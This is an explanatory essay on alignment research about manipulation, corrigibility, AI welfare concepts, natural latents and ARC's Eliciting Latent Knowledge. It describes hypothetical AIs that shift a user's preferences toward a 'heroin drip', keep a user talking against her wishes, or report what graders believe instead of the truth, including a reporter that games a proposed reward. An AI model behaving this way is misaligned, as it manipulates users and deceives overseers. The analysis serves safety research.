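According to Byrnes, people recognise manipulation by tracing an action back to the will that started it. If Bob lies to Ana about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will and regard Ana as his instrument. Helpfulness, obedience and corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) all involve the same idea, that events should originate in the supervisor's will, not the AI's.

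An AI with a good enough model of Ana would find no such starting point. Her new wish to move came from a sentence about her son, and her old wish to stay came from forty years of habit and perhaps an unhappy month at her sister's flat. The AI could have influenced either wish. Byrnes compares such influence to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether to let the rocks realise their potential. He suspects that very capable AIs will increasingly see people this way, as systems that respond predictably to whatever acts on them. A desire not to manipulate anyone would then have little left to refer to.

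People also use the everyday word "manipulation" inconsistently, because whether they apply it depends partly on whether they like the result. Ana's son might call the AI's remark good advice, while a neighbour who will miss her might call it manipulation.

Byrnes worries about this because the AI he hopes to make safe would want people to feel pleasure and not pain, and would also want to respect their preferences and norms. The first desire alone might lead it to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Respect for preferences should prevent that, but the AI could get round it by gradually shifting people's preferences until they asked for the drip. Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, but he would like a firmer safeguard than a flexible concept of manipulation.

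Several commenters thought that Byrnes had made everyday thought sound more confused than it is. One pointed out that agency also makes sense in a deterministic world, since compatibilists have long argued that a choice can be your own even though it has causes. Another defined deception without mentioning the will. On this definition, one agent deceives another by telling it something false or incomplete that predictably gives it a false belief, which it then acts on in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. Byrnes replied that the word "manipulation" still carries connotations of free will even when an example doesn't mention it.

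The definition of deception seems sound, and knowing Ana better wouldn't undermine it, because whether she has a false belief about a button doesn't depend on how predictable she is. But her adviser told her the truth, so it didn't deceive her unless its silence about her friends left her with a false belief.

### What Ana would otherwise have wanted

Max Harms, who works on corrigible AI, has proposed penalising an AI for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms offers this only as a stopgap, because it discourages good advice as well as manipulation. By this standard, Ana's adviser should probably have kept quiet, since without its advice she would most likely still want to stay. Byrnes objected that plain facts often change what people want.

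Harms replied that the rule covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell you that a shop is closed, even though this changes your plan to go there, but it must not tell you harrowing stories about pigs to change how much you care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still had no idea how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract motive.

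The distinction helps less with Ana. If she has always cared more about her son's peace of mind than about her house, the news about his drives changed only her plan. If the news made her care more about not being a burden, it changed her values. She may not know which happened, and her behaviour is the same either way.

Another baseline is what Ana would conclude after ideal reflection, much as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The AI would be giving counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion, and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, despite the familiar doubt about whether such reflection has a definite result. But he doesn't know how to train a brain-like AI to have this motive for counselling her either.

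The Alignment Research Center has a more elaborate proposal. As one commenter on the essay understood it, the AI should judge an action by consulting the person's possible future selves under all the actions it could take. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. A person who saw it would approve of having seen it. But most of the person's other possible future selves would be horrified by an honest account of its effects, so the AI wouldn't show it.

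Ana's adviser had three options, which would leave her wanting to move with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. If we count a future Ana as approving of the remark about her son whenever she wants to move, and weight the options equally, the average approval is

(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4

This is less than half, so the AI shouldn't mention the drives on their own. But suppose the AI counts ten wordings of the remark as separate options. The average becomes (10 × 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 12, or about 0.78, and the remark is acceptable. The result depends on how the AI divides up and weights its possible actions. The commenter says the proposal acknowledges this difficulty. Still, the method is useful because it doesn't let Ana's approval after the remark settle whether the AI should have made it.

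### Agency as a limit on prediction

Abram Demski's idea of agency in *Vingean agency* (2022) resembles Byrnes's description of everyday thought but treats unpredictability as a fact about the observer. Demski named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than you. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict her moves, but he expects her to get what she wants. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. Once Bob understands the world better than Alice does and can calculate what she will do, she no longer has this kind of agency relative to him.

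Byrnes doesn't think making this idea rigorous would solve his problem. If an AI brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he then made a clever plan to get them, he would still be an agent in Demski's sense. Likewise, Ana may be very ingenious about selling her house and persuading her son to clear out his spare room. Vingean agency concerns how people pursue their desires, but manipulation happens earlier, when somebody changes those desires.

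Byrnes also considers whether agency might be a sound concept in the way that temperature is. An observer who could track the velocity of every particle in a gas could predict its behavior without using temperature, but temperature is still a good concept. A commenter on *Vingean agency* similarly argued that density would still explain why a helium balloon rises even if someone could calculate the paths of all the molecules. Demski replied that theories of agency usually assume an observer who can predict every choice, which he compared to trying to understand entropy without any notion of uncertainty.

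The comparison with temperature supports the everyday concepts only if they, too, still apply when an agent knows all the underlying details. An agent that knows the speed of every atom can still calculate the average energy of motion, so it can keep a goal about temperature. But Vingean agency depends on the observer being unable to predict someone's actions in detail, so a goal of protecting Ana's agency in that sense would no longer apply once the AI understood her well enough to predict what she would do.

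A better candidate might come from control theory, the mathematics of systems such as thermostats. A commenter on Byrnes's essay explained that a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero, which involves no uncaused will. The commenter thought this could rescue much of the normal ontology, in line with the rescue principle. Byrnes agreed that a precise concept can capture much of a muddled one. But a thermostat works equally well whoever sets the dial, so control theory doesn't determine who may change Ana's goals.

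Demski's own suggestion in the comments was to replace "manipulation" with "legitimacy". It draws on a principle from Bas van Fraassen, the critic of Sellars's two images. If P is someone's present probability for a claim A, and P′ is their probability for it at some later time, the principle requires that

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

In words, if you learned that you would later give A a probability of r, you should give it that probability now. It follows that your present probability equals the average of the later ones you expect. There are exceptions, such as opinions you will form while drunk. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise, and he extends the idea to preferences. For example, many people refuse heroin even though they know that taking it would make them want more, because they don't trust the process that would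 produce the desire.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she would be happier with her son, and expects a conversation with her adviser to move her estimate to either 0.9 or 0.1. If she trusts the conversation, she should see only a 0.25 chance of ending at 0.9, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If she learns that the adviser brings nine out of ten people like her to 0.9 whatever their circumstances, her expected final estimate is 0.82 instead of 0.3, which is good reason to distrust the conversation. The adviser's prediction that she would change her mind is no reason for distrust, because the adviser knew about the drives and she did not. Her trust should depend on whether she would still trust her new opinion if she knew how the adviser had chosen what to tell her.

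This improves on asking whose will the decision came from. Demski admits that it doesn't explain what makes a process legitimate, and he expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes found the word helpful but said it wasn't a "True Name", Wentworth's term for a definition precise enough to hold up even when a powerful AI optimises for it.

### An adviser with no preference about the outcome

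Perhaps the adviser should tell Ana what is relevant and have no preference about what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this rule fits everyday intuition well. The adviser would break it by choosing the remark about her son because it was most likely to make her move, but not by mentioning the drives because she had asked how her sons were.

Byrnes rejects the rule because he most wants AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them. He doubts that a brain-like AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive without caring whether its listener understood. The AI has to notice when the listener is confused, try another example and persist. In doing so, it optimises for what the listener believes, and beliefs affect desires.

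A commenter proposed that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not try to change their conclusion. It could check that Ana had grasped both how much her son worries and why her friends regretted moving, and then stop. This seems a sensible rule for advisers, but the AI still has to decide which facts Ana needs to understand. With three facts in favour of moving and thirty against, that choice could determine whether she moves.

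Measures of impact, which penalise an AI for having large effects on the world, do worse. Changing a person's goals usually has large effects, but telling Ana about the drives has the same impact whether it was kind or calculating, since she sells the house either way. Byrnes also considers attainable utility preservation, which roughly means penalising an AI for changing how well various goals could be achieved. He thinks it presupposes agents who freely choose what to do, which is the assumption he set out to avoid.

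### Why a mind might need non-manipulation internally

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an indirect reason to think that a sound concept exists. A general intelligence plausibly works by splitting a problem into smaller ones and passing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. One copy might achieve its subgoal more easily by overwriting another's. If this happened all the time, the mind could never complete a complicated plan, so a capable mind needs something that stops its parts from hacking or manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this, and that people may already use it without being able to state it. He admits that his argument doesn't identify it.

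Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. Only the hottest dryer setting would be quick enough, but it would shrink the sweater. A part of the mind that worked only on drying could solve the problem by deleting the wish to look nice, but Byrnes thinks that minds don't have such separate parts. The larger aim stays active in the background, much as the rest of a painting affects how you see the corner you are looking at.

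Wentworth answered that deleting the wish wouldn't help to dry the sweater. The danger, he said, is that drying it would take attention away from the larger aim, and people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said that people usually notice afterwards and learn from it. He thought the only lesson for AI was the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and feel bad when it violates them.

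Another commenter observed that people set reminders to buy food but don't consider making themselves vomit so they will be hungrier and buy more. People seem to accept some ways of steering their future selves and reject others, which gives Wentworth's argument some support.

But the parts of one mind share a purpose that can be used to judge interference. The point of drying the sweater is to look nice, so a process that ruins the sweater has failed by the mind's own standard. Ana and her adviser share only Ana's purpose, which the adviser's remark may have changed. A mind might also protect its parts without any concept of manipulation. One reader suggested that a sub-process planning a trip to the shop could work with a simplified problem, in which turning left at the lights is an option but brainwashing someone is not. An AI built this way would work well internally but have no concept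 of manipulation to apply to Ana.

### People are helpful anyway

Byrnes raises the obvious objection to his own argument that people manage to be reliably helpful even if their everyday concepts are confused. They still think in terms of free will even when they reject it intellectually, and they have achieved a great deal in science and government. A young AI might develop the same intuitions and do useful work before those intuitions caused any trouble.

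Some mistaken intuitions are harmless. The moon seems to follow you as you walk at night because your visual system places it much too close, but you could still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA by ignoring the intuition and using physics. If an AI likewise stopped using its intuitive picture of people when it made plans, it would also stop using its concept of manipulation, which is part of that picture.

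Even if the AI kept using the concept of manipulation, it might judge its own conduct too leniently. Byrnes notes that people who become good at influencing others usually make full use of the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. The title of Dale Carnegie's bestseller, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AI that wanted Ana to move could sincerely call each of its remarks helpful.

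Both dangers are plausible, but neither makes the concept useless. A commenter suggested telling an AI not to do anything its user would regard as manipulation, and to report borderline cases. Ana's adviser could then say, "I'm mentioning this partly because I think you should move", and tell her about her friends as well, so that she could discount its advice accordingly. Another commenter warned that an AI with a strong aim of its own would look for methods that she wouldn't object to and that its honesty checks wouldn't catch. So the everyday concept is a reasonable guide for an adviser that wants to respect it, but does little to stop one that wants to get round it.

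Byrnes limits his conclusions to brain-like AI and declines to comment on language models. He accepts that people who work on those models will see training an AI to imitate human judgments of good and bad interactions as the obvious solution. He objects that a capable AI could gradually change the human judgments it is imitating.

### If pain only seems to have a feel

Giving the AI a goal that doesn't involve the will, such as reducing Ana's suffering, may not be safer, because some philosophers think the everyday concept of suffering contains a mistake too.

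Illusionists deny the existence of phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to see red or to have a toothache. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to a case in which someone seems to move objects by thought alone. Scientists could accept that the power is real and revise physics, explain the movement by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Theorists of consciousness have the same three options. Illusionists take the third and try to explain why experience seems to have a felt quality.

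Frankish accepts that people have sensory states and are aware of them, but he argues that introspection gives a partial and distorted view, in which a complicated physical state appears to have a simple quality. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A Penrose triangle can't exist in three dimensions, but an open structure can look exactly like one from a single angle. Humphrey thinks introspection gives us a view of the brain from such an angle. Believing the theory doesn't dispel the illusion, so it doesn't relieve pain.

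Frankish defends strong illusionism, the view that there are no feels at all. There are only physical properties that introspection typically misrepresents as feels, which he calls quasi-phenomenal properties. He distinguishes this view from a weaker one, on which feels are real but lack some of the features people think they have, such as being impossible to describe.

If he is right, what did the goal of reducing Ana's suffering refer to? Frankish cites the philosopher Georges Rey's distinction between two concepts of pain. The "weak" concept is functional, and covers sensory information about where a pain is and how intense it is, as well as how people in pain behave. The "strong" concept adds a quality that people take to be the immediate object of the experience and the cause of the behaviour. Illusionists reject only the strong concept.

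The difference matters to an AI whose goal uses the strong concept. Suppose a painkiller spares Ana pain that the AI scores as a harm of 10, but adds a small risk to her life, which the AI scores separately as a harm of 1. At first it gives her the drug. Later it becomes 95 per cent confident in illusionism and concludes that pain in the strong sense probably doesn't exist. The expected benefit of the drug falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the harm of 1, so the AI stops giving it to her, even though she is in the same state as before and is begging for it.

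Most people would say that the AI has misunderstood what they cared about. But Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, argues that illusionists can't dismiss the problem so quickly. People naturally think that pain is bad because of how it feels. Illusionists who accept this link between feeling and value may have to revise their ethics, perhaps in uncomfortable ways. Those who deny it must explain why such a plausible link doesn't hold. Kammerer concludes that illusionism may have important ethical consequences, not that it is false.

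Many philosophers think illusionism is false. In *Illusionism's discontent*, Katalin Balog argues that feels are real and physical. She says Frankish presents illusionism as the least unpalatable of three defective options. She answers, roughly, that pain could be a brain state even if no description of neurons ever makes this obvious. A more common objection is that pain can't merely seem to hurt, because seeming to hurt is hurting. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto calls this assumption "No-Gap" and argues that illusionists can resist it, so refuting them is harder than most realists suppose. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish replies to his critics that such objections assume people have feels, when the dispute is about whether they have feels or only the illusion of them.

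An AI's designers don't have to wait for an answer. They could define suffering as whatever state Ana is in when she sincerely says that it hurts. That state has a feel if realists are right and only seems to have one if illusionists are right, but the AI would give her the painkiller in both cases.

That definition is less useful for creatures that can't report anything, or for programs that report pain because they have learned to imitate people. In those cases, the AI would need to know which feature of Ana's state makes it bad. Kammerer has suggested looking to desires instead of feelings, so that Ana's pain would be bad because she wants it to stop. He prefers strong illusionism himself, but writes in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) that every plausible physicalist theory has to admit some degree of illusion. His suggestion would therefore also interest physicalists who reject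 strong illusionism.

Defining welfare as getting what one wants also has drawbacks. Desire may be as vague as feeling, and people may think their desires matter largely because of how those desires feel. The definition is also dangerous for an AI adviser to use. If Ana's welfare consists in getting what she wants, the adviser can improve it either by giving her what she wants or by making her want what she has. It would then need a sound account of manipulation to rule out the second method.

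### Whose concept of a person?

Byrnes says his account of the will is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. He cites *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to have rather different intuitions about free will and responsibility. He adds that advanced meditators lose the sense of an Active Self, although he considers the picture that replaces it just as mistaken. Byrnes admits he struggles to understand these perspectives, and doubts they would solve his technical problem. Intuitions also vary within the West, where one commenter on the essay grew up thinking of choices as free and also, by their own account, as something an algorithm could explain, at least in principle.

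This evidence is thin, but it could count both against and for building on these concepts. If cultures differ about responsibility, designers who want to base an AI's values on the human concept of manipulation have to choose one culture's version. Some families would think it worse to conceal the son's nightly drives from Ana, because a parent is entitled to know what the children are going through, while others would see telling her as a way of pressuring her. But if some cultures distinguish honest advice from trickery without believing in an uncaused will, the distinction doesn't depend on that belief, and Byrnes's diagnosis is less damaging than it looks.

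The concept of a self causes a different problem when an AI applies it to itself. In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, an essay co-written with the AI model Claude Opus 4, Kulveit (2025) asks what "I" refers to when such a model uses it. It could refer to a single response, a conversation, the stored parameters that can run millions of conversations, or the whole family of models. Humans rarely face this question because each has one body and one continuous life.

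Kulveit describes how people could settle the question by accident. They approach a model with assumptions about what kind of self it has, and the model, which learned to predict text, behaves as they expect. The behaviour confirms their assumptions, and records of it enter later models' training data. Eventually, a model might acquire something like a human self and an unnecessary fear of ending. Kulveit worries that this could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and thinks that well-meaning advocates of AI rights may be especially likely to bring it about.

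Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting persons, talks to Ana in forty separate conversations a week, and comes to regard each conversation as a person. It would then believe it had forty deaths a week to prevent, which would give it a reason to keep Ana talking when she wants to go to sleep. Its concept of Ana is sound, but it has wrongly extended the concept of a person, which suits beings with one body, to a system that can run many copies and stop any of them.

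Kulveit recommends weaker assumptions and new concepts that fit AI. One commenter on the essay thought this impossible in practice, because a model that learned from human writing has only human concepts. This commenter read the essay's own suggestions, some of which Claude wrote, as Buddhist-flavoured human clichés rather than reports from an alien mind. Another commenter expected future models with lasting memory to fit the human concept of a self much better, because their goals and decisions would persist. Kulveit concedes that some sense of self may develop in any agent, so the human concept may not be wrong for every AI.

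Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving an AI a goal about Ana's welfare that doesn't require the AI to have a view about its own welfare. But by Sellars's standard, treating Ana as a person means seeing oneself as a fellow member of her community. An AI that did this would have to work out how much of the human concept of a self applied to it.

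## When one model's concepts can be expressed in another's

Ana's AI can't use even a sound concept of welfare if nothing in the AI's model corresponds to it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this difficulty is general, because people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, Ana wants her younger son to be happy, and she infers his happiness from his face and voice.

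Let Z stand for the latent variables in Ana's model, D for everything she has observed, and u(Z) for how good she considers the situation. She can act only on her estimate, E[u(Z) | D], but she wants u(Z) itself to be high. An AI that aimed to maximize her estimate could raise it by changing what she sees. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person misses a genocide in one world because no picture shows it, and gives a low rank to another where mass graves appear on the news. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

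Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. People can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions can't be expressed in their model. A medieval farmer's model, for example, would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

u(Z) makes sense only inside Ana's model, so the AI can't solve the problem just by aiming at u(Z) directly. Suppose Ana leaves food at a family shrine every week because she wants the spirits of her grandparents to be happy. The AI's model contains the shrine, the food and Ana's beliefs, but no spirits. Telling her that the spirits are pleased would raise her estimate of u(Z) without giving her what she wanted. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because the AI would have something to aim at if it adopted her model, but it would then make worse predictions.

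If Ana's offerings are the only part of her values that depends on the spirits, the AI can ignore the spirits and still look after her family. The problem is more serious if she also thinks of honesty and care for relatives as ways of pleasing her ancestors. If she learned that there are no spirits, she might abandon those values, keep them for other reasons, or decide that honouring the dead never required them to be aware of it. The AI couldn't find out which she would choose by investigating whether spirits exist, and Ana might not trust her own first reaction.

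*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the simpler example of a system that has to find somebody's sister when there is no sister. An AI can report that failure in its own terms because its model includes the concept of a sister, but the model may include spirits only as something that Ana believes in.

Other concepts are more likely to be expressible in another model. Wentworth points out that an alien with a radically different model of the world could still notice trees, because you can learn a good deal about one tree by examining another. Wentworth and a colleague, David Lorell, later based a theorem on a similar idea.

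### The natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who can both observe two things, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of results, but their models may explain those results with completely different latent variables. When can Alice be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers?

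Each agent's latent variable, Λ, has to account fully for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ should tell you nothing more about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You get the same temperature by measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, knowing how the molecules move in one portion doesn't help you predict how they move in the other.

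According to the theorem, if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Bob's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it determines any information they share. That information includes Alice's latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee translation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. In that case, Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent variable too. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, without further constraints, no more general condition guarantees translation.

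That conclusion is about guarantees that hold for every model Bob might have. A concept that fails the test may still translate well into a particular AI's model. Someone who knows more about Bob, for instance that he learned from human writing, may be able to guarantee more.

The proof that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's assumes only that hers is redundant, meaning that separate observations would each reveal it, and that his mediates between those observations. So designers who want a human concept to survive a change of model should mainly ask whether it is redundant.

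### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose that someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the proportion of heads in either half estimates p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 500)

which is at most √(0.25 / 500), or about 0.022. If 350 of the first 500 flips are heads, Alice puts the bias at about 0.7 and expects about 350 heads in the second half, give or take 15. If she had started with no idea of the bias and ignored the first half, she would have had to allow for anything from 0 to 500.

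Bob may have no concept of bias. His model might instead describe how the metal is distributed in the coin and how the flipper's thumb moves. But if he makes the same predictions as Alice, his model must carry information from the first half of the flips to the second, and one could use that information to work out the bias to within a few hundredths.

Neither half fixes the bias exactly, so redundancy holds only approximately here. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version of the theorem that allows for error. They measure uncertainty in bits, where 0 bits is certainty and 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent variable, and Bob's falls short of full mediation by at most ε_med bits, then the uncertainty that remains about hers, given his, is at most

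ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely at the start, knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

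Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where either side is almost equally likely to win. A small average error can therefore hide an almost total failure in a few borderline cases. If the concept of consent carried over to an AI's model with an equally small average error, it might still be useless for the patients whose consent is hardest to judge.

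### Do "person", "consent" and "welfare" qualify?

Nobody has shown that any of these concepts is a natural latent. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone learning the theory, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing anything like friendship or goodness. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but leaves working through them for later.

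Wentworth and Lorell don't regard the theory as finished either. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), they call natural latents a foothold and say they now work mainly on finding the next foothold. The theory explains a lot about what information a high-level description must contain, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the variables. A commenter on the update doubted that the approach would ever reach human values, because concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural only for minds built like ours.

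"Person" is the most likely of the three concepts to be expressible in another model's terms. If someone filmed Ana on Monday and again on Thursday, either film would be enough to identify her by her face, her voice and her stories about her sons. Any model that fully explained why the two films have so much in common would have to contain enough information to tell that both show Ana. This covers ordinary identification, but it doesn't settle whether a copy of her mind, or either of two people who each had half her brain, would be Ana, because all of them would tell the same stories.

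Welfare is a harder case. Suppose Ana is well half the time, so there is initially 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she is well. Her son visits on Monday, and her doctor runs tests on Tuesday. Assume that both are equally likely to judge correctly whether she is well, and that the AI's model accounts perfectly for the connection between their findings.

| Chance that each judgment is correct | Uncertainty that each leaves (bits) | Upper limit on the uncertainty that the AI's model leaves (bits) |
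|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The AI's model might still represent her welfare very well, since 0.94 is only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

More evidence can help, just as 500 coin flips reveal more than one flip does. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for this reason. If 25 people judge whether Ana is well, and each is right 90 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong less than once in a million times. But if Ana hides her sadness from everyone, all 25 will be wrong together. Their observations will then redundantly record that she seems well, so the theorem would guarantee a translation of "seems well" but not of "is well". People care about the difference, which was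 Wentworth's original problem.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. If Ana agrees to an operation, there is plenty of evidence that she agreed, including a signed form, a recording and a nurse's memory. There is less evidence of whether she understood the risks, and there may be hardly any of whether she felt free to refuse.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about other things. This matters because people want a capable AI largely to predict things they can't. Ana's AI might agree with her sons about how she will behave at dinner but disagree about what a scan will show. A concept could then carry over if the dinners alone were enough to reveal it.

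Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. So designers looking for Ana's welfare in the AI's model would still face the problem of not knowing how the model represents it.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, aims at a related result. According to the post *elementary condensation*, the theory roughly implies that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will arrive at the same concepts. Another post, *condensation and relevance*, explains that under further assumptions, agents who agree about some objective observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments, would also share many abstract concepts. This is encouraging for concepts that people have because those concepts organise observations efficiently.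 But people may instead have the concept of consent because they want to know what they are allowed to do to each other.

### One concept, many physical forms

The simplest translation uses what philosophers of science call a bridge law, a rule that links a term in one theory to a term in another. For example, a gas is hot exactly when its molecules have a high average energy of motion. Pärnpuu argues that bridge laws work for heat but fail where a concept is multiply realised, meaning that many different physical states can be instances of it. Humans and chimpanzees can both feel pain although their brains differ, and a person may feel the same pain twice with their brain in a different state each time.

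Pärnpuu compares this to blue eyes, which can result from different combinations of genes. An agent that knew of only one combination wouldn't realise it was missing others. It could correct the mistake by looking at people's eyes, but pain is harder to check, since people can hide it or pretend to have it. Pärnpuu thinks more observation will be enough in some cases, but in others the agent will need to understand the theory behind both descriptions.

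Multiple realisation is compatible with the natural latents theorem, because a function can assign the same value to many different states. But it makes the function harder to find. Suppose Ana's AI has identified forty patterns of brain activity that accompany pain in humans. An octopus shows none of them, so the AI can't tell from the list whether an injured octopus is in pain.

### Concepts that depend on a community

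Pärnpuu also observes that a pointing finger can be harmless in one culture and very insulting in another. The two gestures may be physically identical, so a translation based only on the hand cannot distinguish them. It must also include the people present and what they expect of one another. Likewise, whether a nod counts as consent depends on the conventions of Ana's hospital as well as on what is happening in her brain.

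Commenters on *A Test Suite for Concepts* found honesty a difficult concept for this reason. One asked whether a person who puts out poisoned bait for ants is being dishonest. The bait deceives the ants, which carry it home as food, but hardly anyone would call it dishonest, presumably because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might see humans the same way. Another commenter compared two armies. One that lays an ambush deceives its enemy without being dishonest in the ordinary sense, but one that waves a white flag to lure the enemy into a trap abuses a signal that both sides want to be able to trust.

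Another commenter suggested that words like "honesty" and "pest" have approval or disapproval built into their definitions. If so, two people could agree on every prediction about who will say what to whom and still disagree about who is being dishonest. Redundancy would then fail, because observations they both accept would not determine the answer.

### Several mappings that fit equally well

Even if people agreed about familiar cases, more than one translation could fit all their judgments. Suppose the AI's model distinguishes thirty kinds of situation in which a patient might or might not have consented, and people have judged twenty of them. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to classify the other ten, all consistent with those judgments. De Blanc's search for a map between two corridors had a similar problem, since it could stop at several different answers.

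A preference for simple rules would remove most of the 1,024 candidates, but the simplest rule might be that anyone who nods has consented. It would be better to narrow them down using cases where the candidates give different answers. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts, without assuming what kind of concepts they are, if its data come from sufficiently diverse classes. In Ana's case, designers would want examples of patients who nodded without understanding and of patients who understood but refused. This works only if somebody can tell that a patient has not understood, and the most worrying cases are those in which only the AI can tell.

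### Training an AI to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on such cases in December 2021. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called it closely related to ontology identification.

The report separates the AI into a predictor, which forecasts what will happen, and a reporter, which answers people's questions by reading the predictor's internal state. Suppose the question is whether Ana is well. Developers train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer, and reward it for giving that answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to Ana's being well and reports it. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person who had seen the same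 evidence would believe and gives that as its answer.

If people correctly judge 990 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator agrees with them 990 times and a perfect human simulator agrees 1,000 times. Training would therefore favour the simulator. If the developers remove the ten mistakes, both agree with people on all 990 remaining cases. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular explanation of the report, points out, the AI then has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they believe. The translator and the simulator would give different answers later, for example when Ana is smiling at the camera but the predictor's state reflects an illness that no one has noticed.

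ARC offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. One proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* is to reward a reporter if its answers are harder to predict or if they change more when the predictor's state changes. A human simulator would answer that Ana was well whenever she looked well, but a direct translator's answer would also depend on what the predictor had inferred about her.

ARC describes a reporter that defeats this proposal. If a person who saw Ana smiling would give her an 80 per cent chance of being well, the reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "well" 80 per cent of the time and "unwell" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but not with Ana's health. ARC adds that if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is simpler and faster too.

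Other researchers have since developed benchmarks for the problem and methods that try to read a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the difficulty mathematically precise, though they offer no solution. They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model makes most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a capable enough AI with enough information are always true. This might suggest that developers need only reward true answers.

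They then prove that rewarding true answers is not enough. If the people or systems that grade the answers make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, any AI that reliably maximises its reward will give answers that match the graders' beliefs. If the graders are perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates them. For example, if an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in a training set, an AI that learns to recognise correct code will get the same score as one that learns to predict the engineer's labels. The two will differ only on code with flaws the engineer would miss.

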